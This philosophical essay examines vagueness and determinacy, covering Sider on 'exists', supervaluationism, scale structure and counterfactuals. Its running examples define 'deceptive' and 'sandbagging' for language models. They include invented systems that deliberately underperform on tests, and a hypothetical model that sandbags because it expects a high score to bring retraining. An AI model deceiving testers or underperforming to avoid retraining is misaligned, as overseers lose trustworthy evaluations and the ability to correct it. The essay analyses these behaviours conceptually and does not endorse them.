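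A defender could reply that full information includes the fact that the order makes a difference, so naturalists who knew how their rivals would have reached a different classification might revise their own to match, though nothing guarantees that they would. Some people also settle on a use of a word that no further evidence would change, and which use they settle on can depend on what they heard first. More generally, what we would say with complete information seems a poor guide to what we mean now, because that information might change our view of the world so much that we would give up most of our present words, as chemists gave up "phlogiston".

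The two colleagues who disagree about Fable already have the information that seems relevant but still apply "sandbagging" differently. Perhaps one learned the word from cases of models following instructions to fail, and the other from cases of developers hiding what their products could do. They might agree if each knew how the other learned the word. If they didn't, this theory would give no more reason than Sider's to think that one of them has the right meaning.

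## Why unrestricted "exists" may be determinate when "deceptive" is not

Sider thinks that "exists" has a single best meaning when we use it without restriction. His reasons don't apply to "fragile" or "deceptive", and seeing why helps locate one source of their indeterminacy.

### Quantifiers with and without limits

"All", "some" and "there is" are quantifiers. The things a quantifier covers on a given occasion are its domain, which usually has unstated limits. A host who says "all the beer is cold" isn't talking about the beer in other people's houses. These limits can be vague. Suppose a guest has left a warm crate of beer in a car outside. The host's remark is false if the domain includes the crate and true if it includes only the beer in the house, and the host may never have thought about the car. Torza, in *Vague Existence*, gives the example of someone who says "There are over 21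 million people" about Greater Mexico City. The city has no sharp edge, so it may be unsettled which people the remark covers.

The usual picture of candidate meanings fits these cases well. There is a crate inside one possible domain and outside another, and two guests who disagree about the host's remark can both accept this.

An unrestricted quantifier ranges over absolutely everything. People who ask whether there are numbers, or whether anything exists besides particles, usually want an unrestricted answer. Many expressions have an unrestricted counterpart, which is what remains when we remove every limit on what they range over. The unrestricted counterpart of the host's remark is the claim that all beer everywhere is cold. That claim is false and wouldn't help anyone at the party, but nobody has to decide whether beer in the car counts.

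### Why existence might seem vague

Questions about parts and wholes can make even unrestricted existence seem vague. Båve points out in *How to Precisify Quantifiers* that most people would deny that there is anything made up of the star Alpha Centauri and his left thumb. They accept that there are molecules, whose parts hold together much more tightly. Cases such as a school of fish fall in between, and we aren't sure whether there is one further thing or only the fish.

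Torza imagines someone soldering two pieces of metal together. If the pieces make up a larger object once they are connected, some amount of interaction between their particles must be enough to connect them, but no exact amount seems right. So at some moment during the soldering, it seems vague whether there is an object made up of both pieces.

The vague expression here might be "made up of" rather than "there is". Sider gets round this by counting. Suppose that the two pieces had no smaller parts, and that nothing else existed. To ask whether they make up a further object is then to ask whether there are at least three things, and we can express that using only the vocabulary of logic:

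∃x∃y∃z (x ≠ y & x ≠ z & y ≠ z)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the formula means that there is an x, a y and a z, no two of which are identical. "And", "not" and "identical" don't seem to be vague. If it is vague how many things there are, then, "there is" must be the vague part. (Strictly, we should count only concrete things, to leave out numbers and sets. Torza argues that vagueness in "concrete" makes no difference, because an object made up of two definitely concrete pieces would definitely be concrete too.)

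### The argument about domains

Sider assumes that every vague word has several precisifications. For "bald", these differ only in which people they cover, and everyone agrees that the people exist. He argues that we can't give the same kind of explanation for unrestricted "there is". Applied to the two pieces of metal, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose it is vague whether there is an object made up of both pieces, because "there is" has a wide precisification and a narrow one.
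2. The sentence is true on the wide one and false on the narrow one. The natural explanation is that an object made up of both pieces is in the wide domain but not in the narrow one.
3. If an object in the wide domain is made up of both pieces, then there is an object made up of both pieces.
4. So there definitely is such an object, which contradicts the supposition that this is vague.

The narrow quantifier also leaves something out, so it was never unrestricted. In the beer example, the corresponding step was safe because everyone agreed that the crate existed and could then ask whether it was in the domain. With an unrestricted quantifier, asking whether something exists is the same as asking whether it is in the domain.

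"There is" differs from predicates in this respect. Sider compares a dispute in ethics. Utilitarians think that right actions are the ones that maximise utility, and Kantians think they are the ones that conform to the categorical imperative. Both sides agree that the two properties exist, but disagree about which one is rightness. People who disagree about whether the two pieces make up a third object can't reach a similar agreement. Someone who denies that there is a third object won't accept that "there is" has any unrestricted meaning on which the other side is correct, because they think there is nothing extra to put in the domain.

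Disputes about "fragile" and "deceptive" resemble the one about rightness. If one person thinks a fragile thing must break in at least 10 cases out of 100 and another thinks it must break in at least 50, both can accept that there are two properties. So the argument about domains gives no reason to think "fragile" is determinate, even if it works for "exists".

### Replies to the argument

Sider considers three ways to defend vague existence. First, its defenders could insist that "there is" has precisifications without describing them, but this would leave the vagueness unexplained. Second, they could describe the precisifications in a language about stuff instead of things, using it to say how metal is distributed without counting any objects. Sider replies that this language would need its own version of "there is", which would raise the same problem. Third, they could find other sentences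 that have clear truth values and can serve as sharpened versions of the vague one.

Sider (2009), in *Against Vague and Unnatural Existence*, gives an example of the third approach. Suppose that a and b are attached to degree 0.8 on some scale, which is a borderline amount. We could sharpen "Something is made up of a and b" in two ways:

- **Strict:** Something is made up of a and b, and any two of its parts are attached at least to degree 0.9.
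- **Lenient:** a and b are attached at least to degree 0.7.

The strict version is false and the lenient one is true, and we can say so without comparing any domains. Sider objects that the lenient version isn't a sharpening of the original sentence, because the original claims that there is a further object, while the lenient version is only about how firmly a and b are attached. But he admits that this objection rests on an undefended intuition about meaning, in which he has little confidence. He also concedes that the argument about domains shows at most that precisifications of "there is" can't differ in their domains, not that there are none.

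Båve describes precisifications that avoid both problems. He introduces new quantifiers by stipulating rules for them, rather than translating whole sentences. One such quantifier, "something-0.7", might follow the usual logic of "something", plus the rule that something-0.7 is made up of certain things if and only if they are connected at least to degree 0.7. "Something-0.9" has the same rule with 0.9 in place of 0.7. If the two pieces of metal are connected to degree 0.8, it is true that something-0.7 is made up of them and false that something-0.9 is.

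These sentences have the same form as the original, so Sider can't object that they no longer have the right form. Båve also avoids using the ordinary "something" to explain the difference. A speaker who uses something-0.7 can say that the stricter quantifier leaves an object out, but it doesn't follow that it leaves out anything in the ordinary sense.

Båve's precisifications must still agree with the clear cases, which rules out a quantifier so strict that "there are molecules" is false. It also rules out one so lenient that the star and his thumb make up something, if it is definitely false that any such thing exists. Båve claims to show only that Sider's argument against vague existence fails, not that existence is vague.

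Sider's earlier work suggests a response. He argues that adopting a rule about "there is" can't ensure that there is a third object, because there may not be one. People could agree to say "there is an F" whenever the philosopher Nelson Goodman says there is one, but their sentence would no longer be about existence. Båve's quantifiers are much closer to ours than that. Whether they are close enough depends on whether one meaning of "there is" is better than the others, and the argument about domains doesn't settle that.

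Torza objects to the last step of the argument instead. A contradiction shows that "existence is vague" isn't true, but the sentence may be vague rather than false, so it doesn't follow that existence is precise. Torza points out that it can be vague which precisifications a word has. "Blue" might have one precisification for each wavelength from 450 to 490 nanometres, but the range from 455 to 495 would do just as well. So perhaps it is vague whether existence is vague, vague whether that is vague, and so on without end. Torza calls this "super-vague" existence.

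Loss replies in *Against 'Against 'Against Vague Existence''* that this doesn't give us an unsettled choice between meanings. Torza's defender can offer only one precisification of "existence", and then has to say that it is vague whether there are others. But a word's meaning is unsettled in the usual way only if it has several precisifications. Loss thinks that super-vague existence makes better sense if the world itself is indeterminate. If that is right, the vagueness of existence is unlike that of "fragile", which people could remove by agreeing on a threshold.

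### Existence as the most natural candidate

Sider's other argument is that unrestricted "there is" passes the best-candidate test, because one candidate for its meaning is far more natural than the rest. In 2003, he admitted that he had no further argument for the claim about naturalness.

By 2009 Sider was arguing that we usually take the basic vocabulary of our most successful theories to mark real divisions in the world. We think the basic predicates of physics do so for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to quantifiers, which every successful theory uses. This seems a good reason to think that some meaning of "there is" is highly natural, but it is less clear that only one is. If two of Båve's quantifiers served physics equally well, the argument would support both equally.

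David Liebesman and Matti Eklund argued in 2007 that Sider's two arguments conflict. If existence is more natural than the rival candidates, there must be some rivals. But the argument about domains seems to show that there aren't any, because a candidate with a smaller domain would leave something out and so wouldn't be unrestricted.

Sider replies that the rivals need not differ in their domains. We could understand them as translations, like the lenient sentence about a and b. He is willing to count almost anything that obeys the logic of "there is" as a candidate, because he thinks most of these candidates are bad. But he concedes, in response to Liebesman and Eklund's objection, that his two arguments depend on each other more than he had thought.

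Eli Hirsch defends quantifier variance, the view that many meanings of "there is" are equally natural. Sider complained that the lenient sentence doesn't look like a claim about existence. Hirsch's supporters could answer that this is true only in English. Speakers of another language might use "there is" to express what the lenient sentence says, and their language would describe the world just as well as ours. Sider accepts that this answer works if quantifier variance is true, so his complaint can settle the dispute only if one meaning of "there is" is more natural than the others.

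Sider compares "or" with "electron". "A or B" is inclusive if it allows both to be true and exclusive if it doesn't. Suppose English leaves this open. If speakers adopted a stricter rule for "or", its meaning would change, because the inclusive and exclusive readings are equally natural. Refining our rules for "electron" need not change its meaning, because only one natural meaning is close to how we use the word. Sider thinks "there is" resembles "electron", whereas on Hirsch's view it is more like "or".

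The case that "exists" is determinate rests mainly on its naturalness, as the case for "gold" does. Even if Sider is right about this, English speakers may sometimes use "there is" in a less demanding way. Someone can say that there are at least two ways to win a chess match without taking a view on whether "ways" are real things. Sider accepts that "there is" could be vague in such uses, and even that most everyday uses could be like this. He claims determinacy only for a use that we reserve for the most natural meaning.

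### Removing the limits from "fragile" and "deceptive"

Dispositional words also have something like a domain. On Vetter's view, it is the range of possible situations in which a thing keeps its intrinsic make-up. We can therefore ask whether "fragile", like "there is", has an unrestricted counterpart that would not require us to choose limits.

Suppose that we try 100 varied cases. A champagne glass breaks in 70 of them, a brick in 5 and a steel bridge in 1. To show how the choice of threshold can matter, the table adds a mug that breaks in 30. (All the figures are invented.)

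| Thing | Cases in which it breaks | In at least 1 | In at least 10 | In at least 50 | In all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champagne glass | 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mug | 30 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brick | 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Steel bridge | 1 | Yes | No | No | No |

"Breaks in some case" is true of all four things, and "breaks in every case" is true of none. We can apply either phrase without choosing a threshold between the two ends of the scale. But neither phrase is a way of making "fragile" precise, because a champagne glass is clearly fragile and a steel bridge clearly isn't. Both intermediate thresholds classify the glass and the bridge correctly, but they disagree about the mug.

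Vetter takes "breakable" to mean roughly "breaks in some case", so if we remove the threshold from "fragile", we get the meaning of a different word. If we also stop holding the bridge's structure fixed, we must include situations in which its builders made it badly, and then even fewer things are unbreakable.

Philosophers can still use the quantifier "there is" to ask what exists after removing its limits, but "fragile" without limits no longer separates fragile things from sturdy ones. This suggests an argument that many dispositional words are indeterminate. The way we use these words doesn't settle their limits, and we can't avoid choosing limits by dropping them, so the words have several candidate meanings unless something else selects one set of limits. The argument combines Sider's view of quantifiers with Vetter's view of dispositions as a kind of possibility, and the combination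 extends what they say.

"Deceptive" works the same way. If it meant "would deceive in some case", it would apply to nearly everyone, since almost any adult would try to create a false belief in some situation, for instance to protect a child from a kidnapper. It would apply to no one if it meant "would deceive in every case", because even a con artist tells the truth about most things.

It seems that language models, too, would deceive in some cases but not in all. The three models that Asad and colleagues tested all deceived when told to give false answers and hardly ever when told to give correct ones. A rule against deploying deceptive systems would ban all three if "deceptive" means deceiving in some case, and none if it means deceiving in every case. To distinguish between them, we have to choose a threshold or narrow the range of cases.

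Narrowing the range can make a standard of "never" useful. A developer might require that a model never deceive its testers about its own test results, and some models might meet this requirement while others failed. The developer doesn't need to choose a percentage, but does have to decide who counts as a tester and which questions are about test results, and these limits can be vague, as with the host's beer.

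### Words that need no unrestricted counterpart

A word may be determinate even if it has no usable unrestricted counterpart. "Gold" and "electron" have no obvious unrestricted counterparts, because we don't get their meanings by restricting something wider, as we do with "the beer". Yet both words probably have a best candidate meaning, and Sider notes that "electron" keeps its meaning even when scientists radically change their beliefs about electrons.

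A dispositional word could be determinate for the same reason. Suppose researchers found a mechanism present in every clear case of deception and absent from every ordinary mistake. "Deceptive" might then mean having that mechanism, even if nobody could say how often a system must deceive to count as deceptive. Results from studies of language models' internals are too mixed to show whether such a mechanism exists.

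A word can also have an unrestricted counterpart and still be indeterminate. Something is "breakable" if it breaks in just one case, but it may be unclear whether a chipped cup has broken. And if quantifier variance is true, unrestricted "there is" may have several equally good meanings. Removing the limits deals with only one source of indeterminacy. "Exists" has an advantage over "deceptive" because we can remove its limits and still have a word we want to use, but to be determinate it must also have a uniquely natural meaning.

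### Scales with endpoints

Linguists have suggested another way a word can have a fixed standard. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally study adjectives that come in degrees. How tall something must be to count as "tall" depends on what we compare it with. "Bent" seems different, because a rod is bent if it has any bend at all, and it is "straight" only if it has none. They call adjectives like "tall" relative and adjectives like "bent", which has a minimum standard, and "straight", which has a maximum one, absolute.

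Their explanation is that some scales have ends. A rod can have no bend at all, but there is no greatest possible bend, which is why we can say "completely straight" but not "completely bent". Neither "completely tall" nor "completely short" sounds right, which suggests that the scale for height has no ends that affect how we use these words. When a scale has an end, that end can serve as the standard, so speakers don't need the context to supply one.

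The two ends of the scale for breaking correspond to "breaks in some case" and "breaks in every case". If "deceptive" has a minimum standard, like "bent", then its ordinary meaning sets the threshold at any deception at all. The weights would also be irrelevant, because as long as every case has some weight, a thing that breaks in even one case scores above zero. The two mugs whose ranking reversed when cold drops counted for more are both breakable by this standard, whatever the weighting.

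Kennedy and McNally describe several tests for telling these adjectives apart. The results for "deceptive" depend on whether it describes a statement or a lasting tendency. The table's entries for "deceptive" are intuitive judgements that some speakers may not share.

| Test | "Bent" | "Tall" | "Deceptive", of an advert | "Deceptive", of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does "slightly" sound natural? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
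| Does "completely" sound natural with the opposite? | Yes, "completely straight" | No, "completely short" | Yes, "completely honest" | Yes, "completely honest" |
| Is it contradictory to deny the word but admit a small amount? | Yes | No | Probably | No |

The last test is the most informative. It is contradictory to say that a door isn't open but is ajar. It sounds almost as bad to say that an advert isn't deceptive but tries to mislead its readers a little. But we can easily say that Ann isn't a deceptive person, although she has deceived people once or twice. So "deceptive" may have a minimum standard when it describes an advert and a relative one when it describes Ann. If we are interested in a system's tendencies, the second use is the relevant one, and its threshold is still unspecified.

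"Completely deceptive" doesn't by itself show that the scale has a top as well as a bottom. Kennedy and McNally point out that "completely" and "totally" sometimes just mean "very". Someone can be totally intrigued by bowling while a friend is even more intrigued, whereas a totally straight line can't get any straighter. If we can say that one advert was completely deceptive and the next was even more so, "completely" means "very" there and isn't evidence of a top. The phrase could also mean that every claim in the advert was deceptive, in which case the number of claims in the advert sets the top.

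It may also be unclear what the scale measures. According to Kennedy and McNally, a "much admired" politician is probably one whom many people admire, a "much talked about" programme may be one that people have discussed many times, and a "much despised" neighbour may have one very bitter enemy. "Deceptive" comes from "deceive", and we could similarly measure how many people a system deceives, how often it does so or how wrong they end up. These measures can rank systems differently. With a minimum standard, the choice of measure hardly matters, since a system that never deceives anyone scores zero on all three.

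Kennedy and McNally say that an endpoint is only the default standard and has exceptions. "Fragile" looks like one, if its scale has a bottom where a thing couldn't break at all. We can call something "slightly fragile", but a steel bridge isn't fragile just because it would break in one case out of 100. "Breakable" fits the default much better.

Dinges (2023) notes that the theory, though now widely accepted, also conflicts with how people use "bent" and "straight". Few real sticks are perfectly straight, so the theory makes "The stick is straight" almost always false and "The stick is bent" almost always true. Ordinarily, we think the first is often true and the second is informative. The problem would be worse for "deceptive", because if any deception in any possible case were enough, calling somebody deceptive would tell us almost nothing.

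Defenders of the theory reply that people speak loosely. Someone may call a large theatre "empty" when a few people are in it, which Kennedy and McNally regard as strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. Siu, in *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, argues that this reply doesn't work for "clean", using an example that begins with this sentence:

Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner than the blue one.

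If "clean" means perfectly clean, "Both towels are clean, and the red one is cleaner" is a contradiction, since nothing is cleaner than perfectly clean. Perhaps the speaker is using the first "clean" loosely. But we can also say that Mary believes both towels are clean and the red one is cleaner, without accusing her of believing a contradiction. We may mean that, as far as Mary can tell, the towels are clean by our standard, or that she believes they are clean by her own standard, which we might not know. Siu argues that an account of loose talk can't explain both readings, and concludes that context helps to set the standard for "clean".

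"Honest" raises the same difficulty. Mary can believe without contradiction that two models are both honest and that one is more honest than the other. If Siu is right about "clean", a model could count as honest without being perfectly honest, and context would have to determine how close to perfect it must be.

Siu also questions the principle Kennedy later used to explain why endpoints become standards. The principle is that speakers should rely as much as possible on the conventional meanings of words, and as little as possible on context. An adjective's meaning includes the ends of its scale, but it also includes all the points in between, and Siu doesn't see why the meaning alone should favour the ends.

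Still, there is evidence that endpoints matter. In an experiment by Syrett and colleagues that Siu describes, adults would pick out "the long one" from two objects even if they would have called both of them long, or neither. They refused to pick out "the full one" from two partly filled jars, and did so only when one jar was full and the other was about two-thirds full. They might have been more flexible if the fuller jar had been very nearly full. So the standard for "full" may move a little, but seems to move much less than the standard for "long". If "honest" works like "full", people could disagree about whether a model that very rarely deceives anyone is honest, but they couldn't lower the standard far enough to include one that deceives people in a third of its conversations.

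## Reasoning when several candidates remain: supervaluationism

Suppose the best-candidate test ends in a tie among the three definitions of "sandbagging" applied earlier to five invented systems: G (a fall of at least 10 points), I (at least one deliberately wrong answer) and U (any fall without an instruction to underperform). Someone reporting on the systems can still make some claims safely, because those claims are true under all three definitions.

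Supervaluationism turns this observation into a theory of truth. Supervaluationists hold that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification ("super-true"), false if it is false on every one ("super-false"), and otherwise neither. In an example by Henryk Mehlberg that Smith quotes, we can draw the limits of Toronto to include or exclude a certain tree on the outskirts, and both ways fit how people use the name. "The tree is in Toronto" is then neither true nor false, but "City Hall is in Toronto" is true wherever we draw the line.

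### From empty names to vague words

Supervaluationism began as a way to handle names that refer to nothing. In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, Van Fraassen (1966) found no plausible reason to call "Pegasus has a white hind leg" true or to call it false. Yet "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" looks like a truth of logic. Van Fraassen therefore considers every way of assigning truth or falsity to the troublesome simple sentences, and works out the truth or falsity of more complex sentences from them in the usual way. Each complete assignment is a classical valuation. Under a supervaluation, a sentence is true only if every classical valuation makes it true, and false only if every one makes it false.

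One classical valuation makes the sentence about the leg true and another makes it false, so the supervaluation gives it no truth value. But they both make the "or" sentence true, since each makes one half of it true. The same goes for any other truth of classical logic, which every classical valuation makes true. A language can therefore contain sentences that are neither true nor false without losing any logical truths. (An exception is the step from "everything" to an empty name. "If everything is mortal, then Pegasus is mortal" can lack a truth value.)

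Fine adapted the method to vague words. Van Fraassen's valuations can assign truth values to simple sentences about Pegasus in any combination. If we did that with vague words, we could count one man as bald and another with less hair as not bald. Fine therefore admits only precisifications that respect penumbral connections, his term for logical ties between borderline claims.

His main example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. Suppose the blob is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is then indefinite, since we could sharpen the two words so that both apply. A logic that adds "indefinite" as a third truth value and calculates the value of an "and" sentence from the values of its parts must give these two sentences the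 same value, because all their parts are indefinite. Supervaluationism can give them different values because it evaluates the whole sentence under each way of sharpening its words.

"Sandbagging" has penumbral connections too. System D deliberately gets four extra questions wrong without being told to, and system A does the same on a larger scale. It would be strange for any definition to count D as sandbagging but not A. "If D sandbags, then A does" is true on all three definitions, although it is unsettled whether D sandbags.

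### Verdicts for the five systems

The table shows the truth value of several sentences on each definition, assuming that G, I and U are the only admissible precisifications. B makes deliberate errors because its instructions require them, C does badly because the marking confuses it, and E doesn't do worse.

| Sentence | G | I | U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbags | True | True | True | Super-true |
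| B sandbags | True | True | False | Indeterminate |
| C sandbags | True | False | True | Indeterminate |
| D sandbags | False | True | True | Indeterminate |
| E sandbags | False | False | False | Super-false |
| C or D sandbags | True | True | True | Super-true |
| B and C both sandbag | True | False | False | Indeterminate |
| B, C and D all sandbag | False | False | False | Super-false |
| Exactly three of the five sandbag | True | True | True | Super-true |

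"C or D sandbags" is super-true because G counts C, I counts D, and U counts both. Neither "C sandbags" nor "D sandbags" is super-true. "B, C and D all sandbag" is super-false because G leaves out D, I leaves out C, and U leaves out B. "Exactly three systems sandbag" is super-true because each definition counts A and two of the others, even though A is the only system that sandbags on every definition.

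We can't work out these verdicts from the verdicts on the parts. "B sandbags" and "C sandbags" are both indeterminate, and so is the sentence that joins them with "and". "B and C both sandbag" and "D sandbags" are both indeterminate too, but joining them with "and" gives a super-false sentence.

### How the verdicts depend on the list

Some of these results would change if we admitted another precisification. Let N be the version of I that excludes instructed cases, so it counts only A and D. If we add N, "Exactly three of the five sandbag" and "B or C sandbags" go from super-true to indeterminate, because both are false on N. "C or D sandbags" is still super-true, since N counts D.

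Adding a precisification can only remove super-truths, so leaving one out can make us too confident. Before asserting something because it holds on every definition we listed, we should check whether someone could reasonably use the word in a way we left out. "Exactly three" is an especially fragile claim, because it is super-true only if every definition happens to apply to exactly three systems.

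Removing a precisification has the opposite effect. If confusion clearly isn't sandbagging, G and U drop out, which leaves I and N. It is then super-true that A and D sandbag and super-false that C and E do, so B is the only borderline case. A super-true or super-false claim keeps its status when we remove precisifications, as long as at least one remains. So if researchers later agree on one admissible definition, they won't have to withdraw any claim they asserted because it was super-true.

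Different people may also work from different lists. *Dealing with conceptual indeterminacy* (Gómez Álvarez and Bennett, 2018) adds "standpoints" to the theory. Each standpoint allows certain precisifications, and a claim is unequivocally true according to a standpoint if it is true on all of them. A regulator who sees only scores might allow any definition that requires a fall of some fixed size between 10 and 15 points. C's score fell by 18 points, so C unequivocally sandbags from the regulator's standpoint. An auditor who can tell which errors were deliberate might allow only I and N, and from that standpoint C unequivocally does not sandbag. Neither finds C a borderline case, but they give opposite answers, and more evidence about C won't resolve the disagreement.

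### Excluded middle without bivalence

Supervaluationists accept the law of excluded middle, that every sentence of the form "P or not P" is true, but reject the principle of bivalence, that every sentence is either true or false. C sandbags on G and U but not on I, so "C sandbags or C doesn't sandbag" is true on all three and therefore super-true. But "C sandbags" is neither super-true nor super-false, so bivalence fails.

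An obvious objection is that an "or" sentence can be true only if one of its parts is. If so, the law of excluded middle implies that either "C sandbags" or "C doesn't sandbag" is true, and bivalence follows. Fine replies that this argument uses "true" in two senses. If "true" means "true on a particular precisification", a true "or" sentence does need a true part, but every sentence is true or false on each precisification, so there are no gaps. If "true" means "super-true", there are gaps, but an "or" sentence can be true without a true part. The objection would succeed only if, in a single sense of "true", there were gaps and every true "or" sentence had a true part.

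He compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever meaning "bank" has, provided we use the same meaning in both halves. But "John went to the bank" is false if "bank" means a financial institution, and "John didn't go to the bank" is false if "bank" means the edge of the river.

Fine limits his defence of excluded middle to indeterminacy in our words. If you press your hand against your eyes and see stars, "I see many stars" might be a vague description of a precise experience, in which case the law applies. But it might be a precise description of a vague experience, and then Fine thinks the law fails. This distinction could matter for definitions that mention intention. If "deliberate" is only a vague word, then definition I isn't fully precise, and we should replace it on the list with several more precise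 versions. If a language model's goals are themselves indeterminate, making our words more precise might not remove the indeterminacy.

### Adding "determinately"

So far we have used "super-true" to describe sentences. We can also add a similar word, "determinately", to the language those sentences belong to. "Determinately P" is true if P is true on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise. It is indeterminate whether P if neither "Determinately P" nor "Determinately not P" is true.

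The position of "determinately" in a sentence affects the meaning. "Determinately, exactly three of the five systems sandbag" is true, but "Exactly three of the five systems determinately sandbag" is false, because only A does. The same applies to names. Smith points out that if the name "the outback" is vague, nothing is determinately the outback, because each precisification assigns the name a different stretch of land. It may still be determinate that there is an outback.

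Adding "determinately" also complicates logic. An argument is classically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. If truth is super-truth, this seems to mean that the conclusion must be super-true whenever all the premises are. In *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, Varzi (2007) calls this a global notion of validity. Global validity agrees with classical logic about every argument with one conclusion, as long as the language has no words like "determinately". Once such words are added, several familiar rules of proof fail.

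One of these rules is conditional proof. If we can validly infer Q from P, the rule lets us conclude that "If P, then Q" is a logical truth. ("If P, then Q" here is false only when P is true and Q is false.) System C provides a counterexample:

1. "C sandbags, so determinately C sandbags" is globally valid. If the premise is true on every precisification, then so is the conclusion, by the definition of "determinately".
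2. By conditional proof, "If C sandbags, then determinately C sandbags" should be a logical truth, and so true on every precisification.
3. On G, C sandbags. But C doesn't determinately sandbag, because it doesn't sandbag on I. So the "if" sentence is false on G.

Contraposition fails in a similar way. The rule lets us infer "not P" from "not Q" whenever Q validly follows from P. Applied to the first step above, it would take us from "C doesn't determinately sandbag" to "C doesn't sandbag". The premise is super-true, but the conclusion is false on G and U. The table gives the details.

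| Sentence | G | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| C sandbags | True | False | True |
| Determinately, C sandbags | False | False | False |
| If C sandbags, then determinately C sandbags | False | True | False |
| C doesn't determinately sandbag | True | True | True |
| C doesn't sandbag | False | True | False |

Allowing proof by cases would have even worse consequences. From "C sandbags" we can infer "Either C determinately sandbags or C determinately doesn't", and we can infer the same thing from "C doesn't sandbag". Since "C sandbags or C doesn't" is super-true, reasoning by cases would then prove that C isn't a borderline case. The same proof would work for any other case, so nothing would be indeterminate.

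Indirect proof, which rejects an assumption because it leads to a contradiction, also fails. "C sandbags, but not determinately" can't be super-true, because if the first part were super-true, the second would be false. So the sentence globally entails a contradiction. But we can't conclude that it is false, since it is true on G and U.

### Local validity

These failures depend on testing validity across all the precisifications at once. We could instead test for local validity. An argument is locally valid if its conclusion is true on every precisification on which all its premises are true. "C sandbags, so determinately C sandbags" isn't locally valid, because on G the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The counterexamples above all rely on an inference of this sort, so they don't arise under local validity. All four rules hold, as they do in classical logic.

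Varzi recommends that supervaluationists adopt local validity. Timothy Williamson had complained that local validity is unfaithful to supervaluationism because its definition doesn't mention super-truth. Varzi replies that we often want to reason from premises that may be neither true nor false. For example, you may be unsure whether someone is small but sure that if he is, anyone shorter is small too. We can't rely on super-truth in this reasoning because the starting assumption isn't super-true.

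Switching to local validity doesn't make our conclusions any less safe, because if a locally valid argument has one conclusion and its premises are true on every precisification, its conclusion is too. We can also define global validity in terms of local validity. The argument "P, so Q" is globally valid if and only if "It is super-true that P, so it is super-true that Q" is locally valid.

Rosanna Keefe prefers to keep global validity and weaken the rules. If Q follows from P, her version of conditional proof lets us conclude only that *if determinately* P, then Q. In our example, this gives "If determinately C sandbags, then determinately C sandbags", which is harmless. But as Varzi reports, Brian Weatherson pointed out that we can't prove even "If P, then P" with the weakened rules alone. We could keep the old rules for arguments without "determinately" and use Keefe's for the rest, but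 this is clumsy. Her rule for conditional proof also implies that whatever is determinate is determinately determinate, which causes trouble if "determinately" is itself vague.

Local validity seems the better choice for arguing about definitions. People often need to suppose that a behavior counts as sandbagging and see what follows, and they should be able to do this without assuming that it counts on every definition.

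### Counterfactuals and dispositions

A claim about a disposition can be indeterminate for a reason that has nothing to do with words such as "sandbagging". The simple conditional analysis relies on claims about what *would* happen, and these can be unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* discusses an old example about two composers, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian:

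- If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet would be Italian.
- If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi would be French.

Neither conditional seems true. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* observes that there is no good reason to think that a world where both men are Italian is closer to the actual world than one where both are French, or vice versa. Lewis concluded that the two worlds are tied for closest, which makes both conditionals false because neither man changes nationality in both worlds.

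Robert Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world. He explained the example by saying that our notion of similarity is indeterminate. On one way of making it precise, both men are Italian in the closest world, and on another, both are French. Neither conditional is super-true. But every way of making similarity precise makes one or the other true, so it is super-true that either Bizet would be Italian or Verdi would be French.

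Stalnaker's view supports conditional excluded middle, the principle that either C would happen if A did, or C would not happen if A did. There is linguistic evidence for it. "No one would decline if they were invited" seems equivalent to "Everyone would not decline if they were invited", as the principle predicts. *Talking about worlds* notes that even Lewis thought it sounded like a contradiction to deny both that Bizet would be Italian and that he would not be.

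On the other side, it seems true that Bizet might be Italian if he and Verdi were compatriots, and also that he might not be. If "He might not be Italian" means that it's false that he would be, then "He would be Italian" is false, not indeterminate. Stalnaker answers that "might" applies to the whole conditional, so "If John had been invited, he might have come" means roughly that it might be that John would have come if invited.

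Unflipped coins supply arguments both for and against conditional excluded middle. Most people say there is a 50% chance that such a coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. These can't both be true, so the chance that one or the other is true should be 100%, as the principle implies. But Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, point out that the principle seems to require a fact about how each unflipped coin would have landed. It is hard to see what could make this fact different for two identical coins. Stalnaker can reply that it is indeterminate how either coin would have landed, so no hidden difference is needed.

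That reply has a drawback if truth is super-truth. When we know that it is indeterminate how a coin would have landed, we know that "It would have landed heads" isn't super-true. The chance that the sentence is super-true is then zero, so the 50% can't be that chance.

For dispositions, the two kinds of indeterminacy combine. Suppose we ask whether system E would sandbag if it expected a high score to lead to retraining, and two worlds where E expects this are equally close. In one, E believes a memo from its developer and deliberately gets ten extra questions wrong. In the other, it hears a rumour and does its best anyway. E sandbags in the first world on all three definitions and in the second on none. Three definitions and two choices of closest world give six combinations, and "E would sandbag" is true on three of them. If we stipulate definition I, two combinations remain and they still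 disagree, so a sharper definition of "sandbagging" wouldn't settle the question. We would have to say how E comes to expect retraining, or ask in what proportion of such cases it sandbags.

Conditional excluded middle and the simple analysis of dispositions together imply that a fair coin is either disposed to land heads when flipped or disposed not to. It seems more natural to say that the coin has neither disposition. An analysis that counts cases allows this, since the coin lands heads in about half of them. This is another reason not to define a disposition by a single conditional, though it isn't an objection to Stalnaker's account of conditionals.

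### True "or" sentences without a true part

In *Vague, So Untrue*, Braun and Sider (2007) object that super-truth doesn't behave like truth. If a patch is on the border between pink and red, "The patch is pink or the patch is red" is super-true, but they don't think it seems true. We want to ask which colour the patch is, and nobody can answer, though not for lack of information. They think our ordinary conception of truth requires a true "or" sentence to have a true part.

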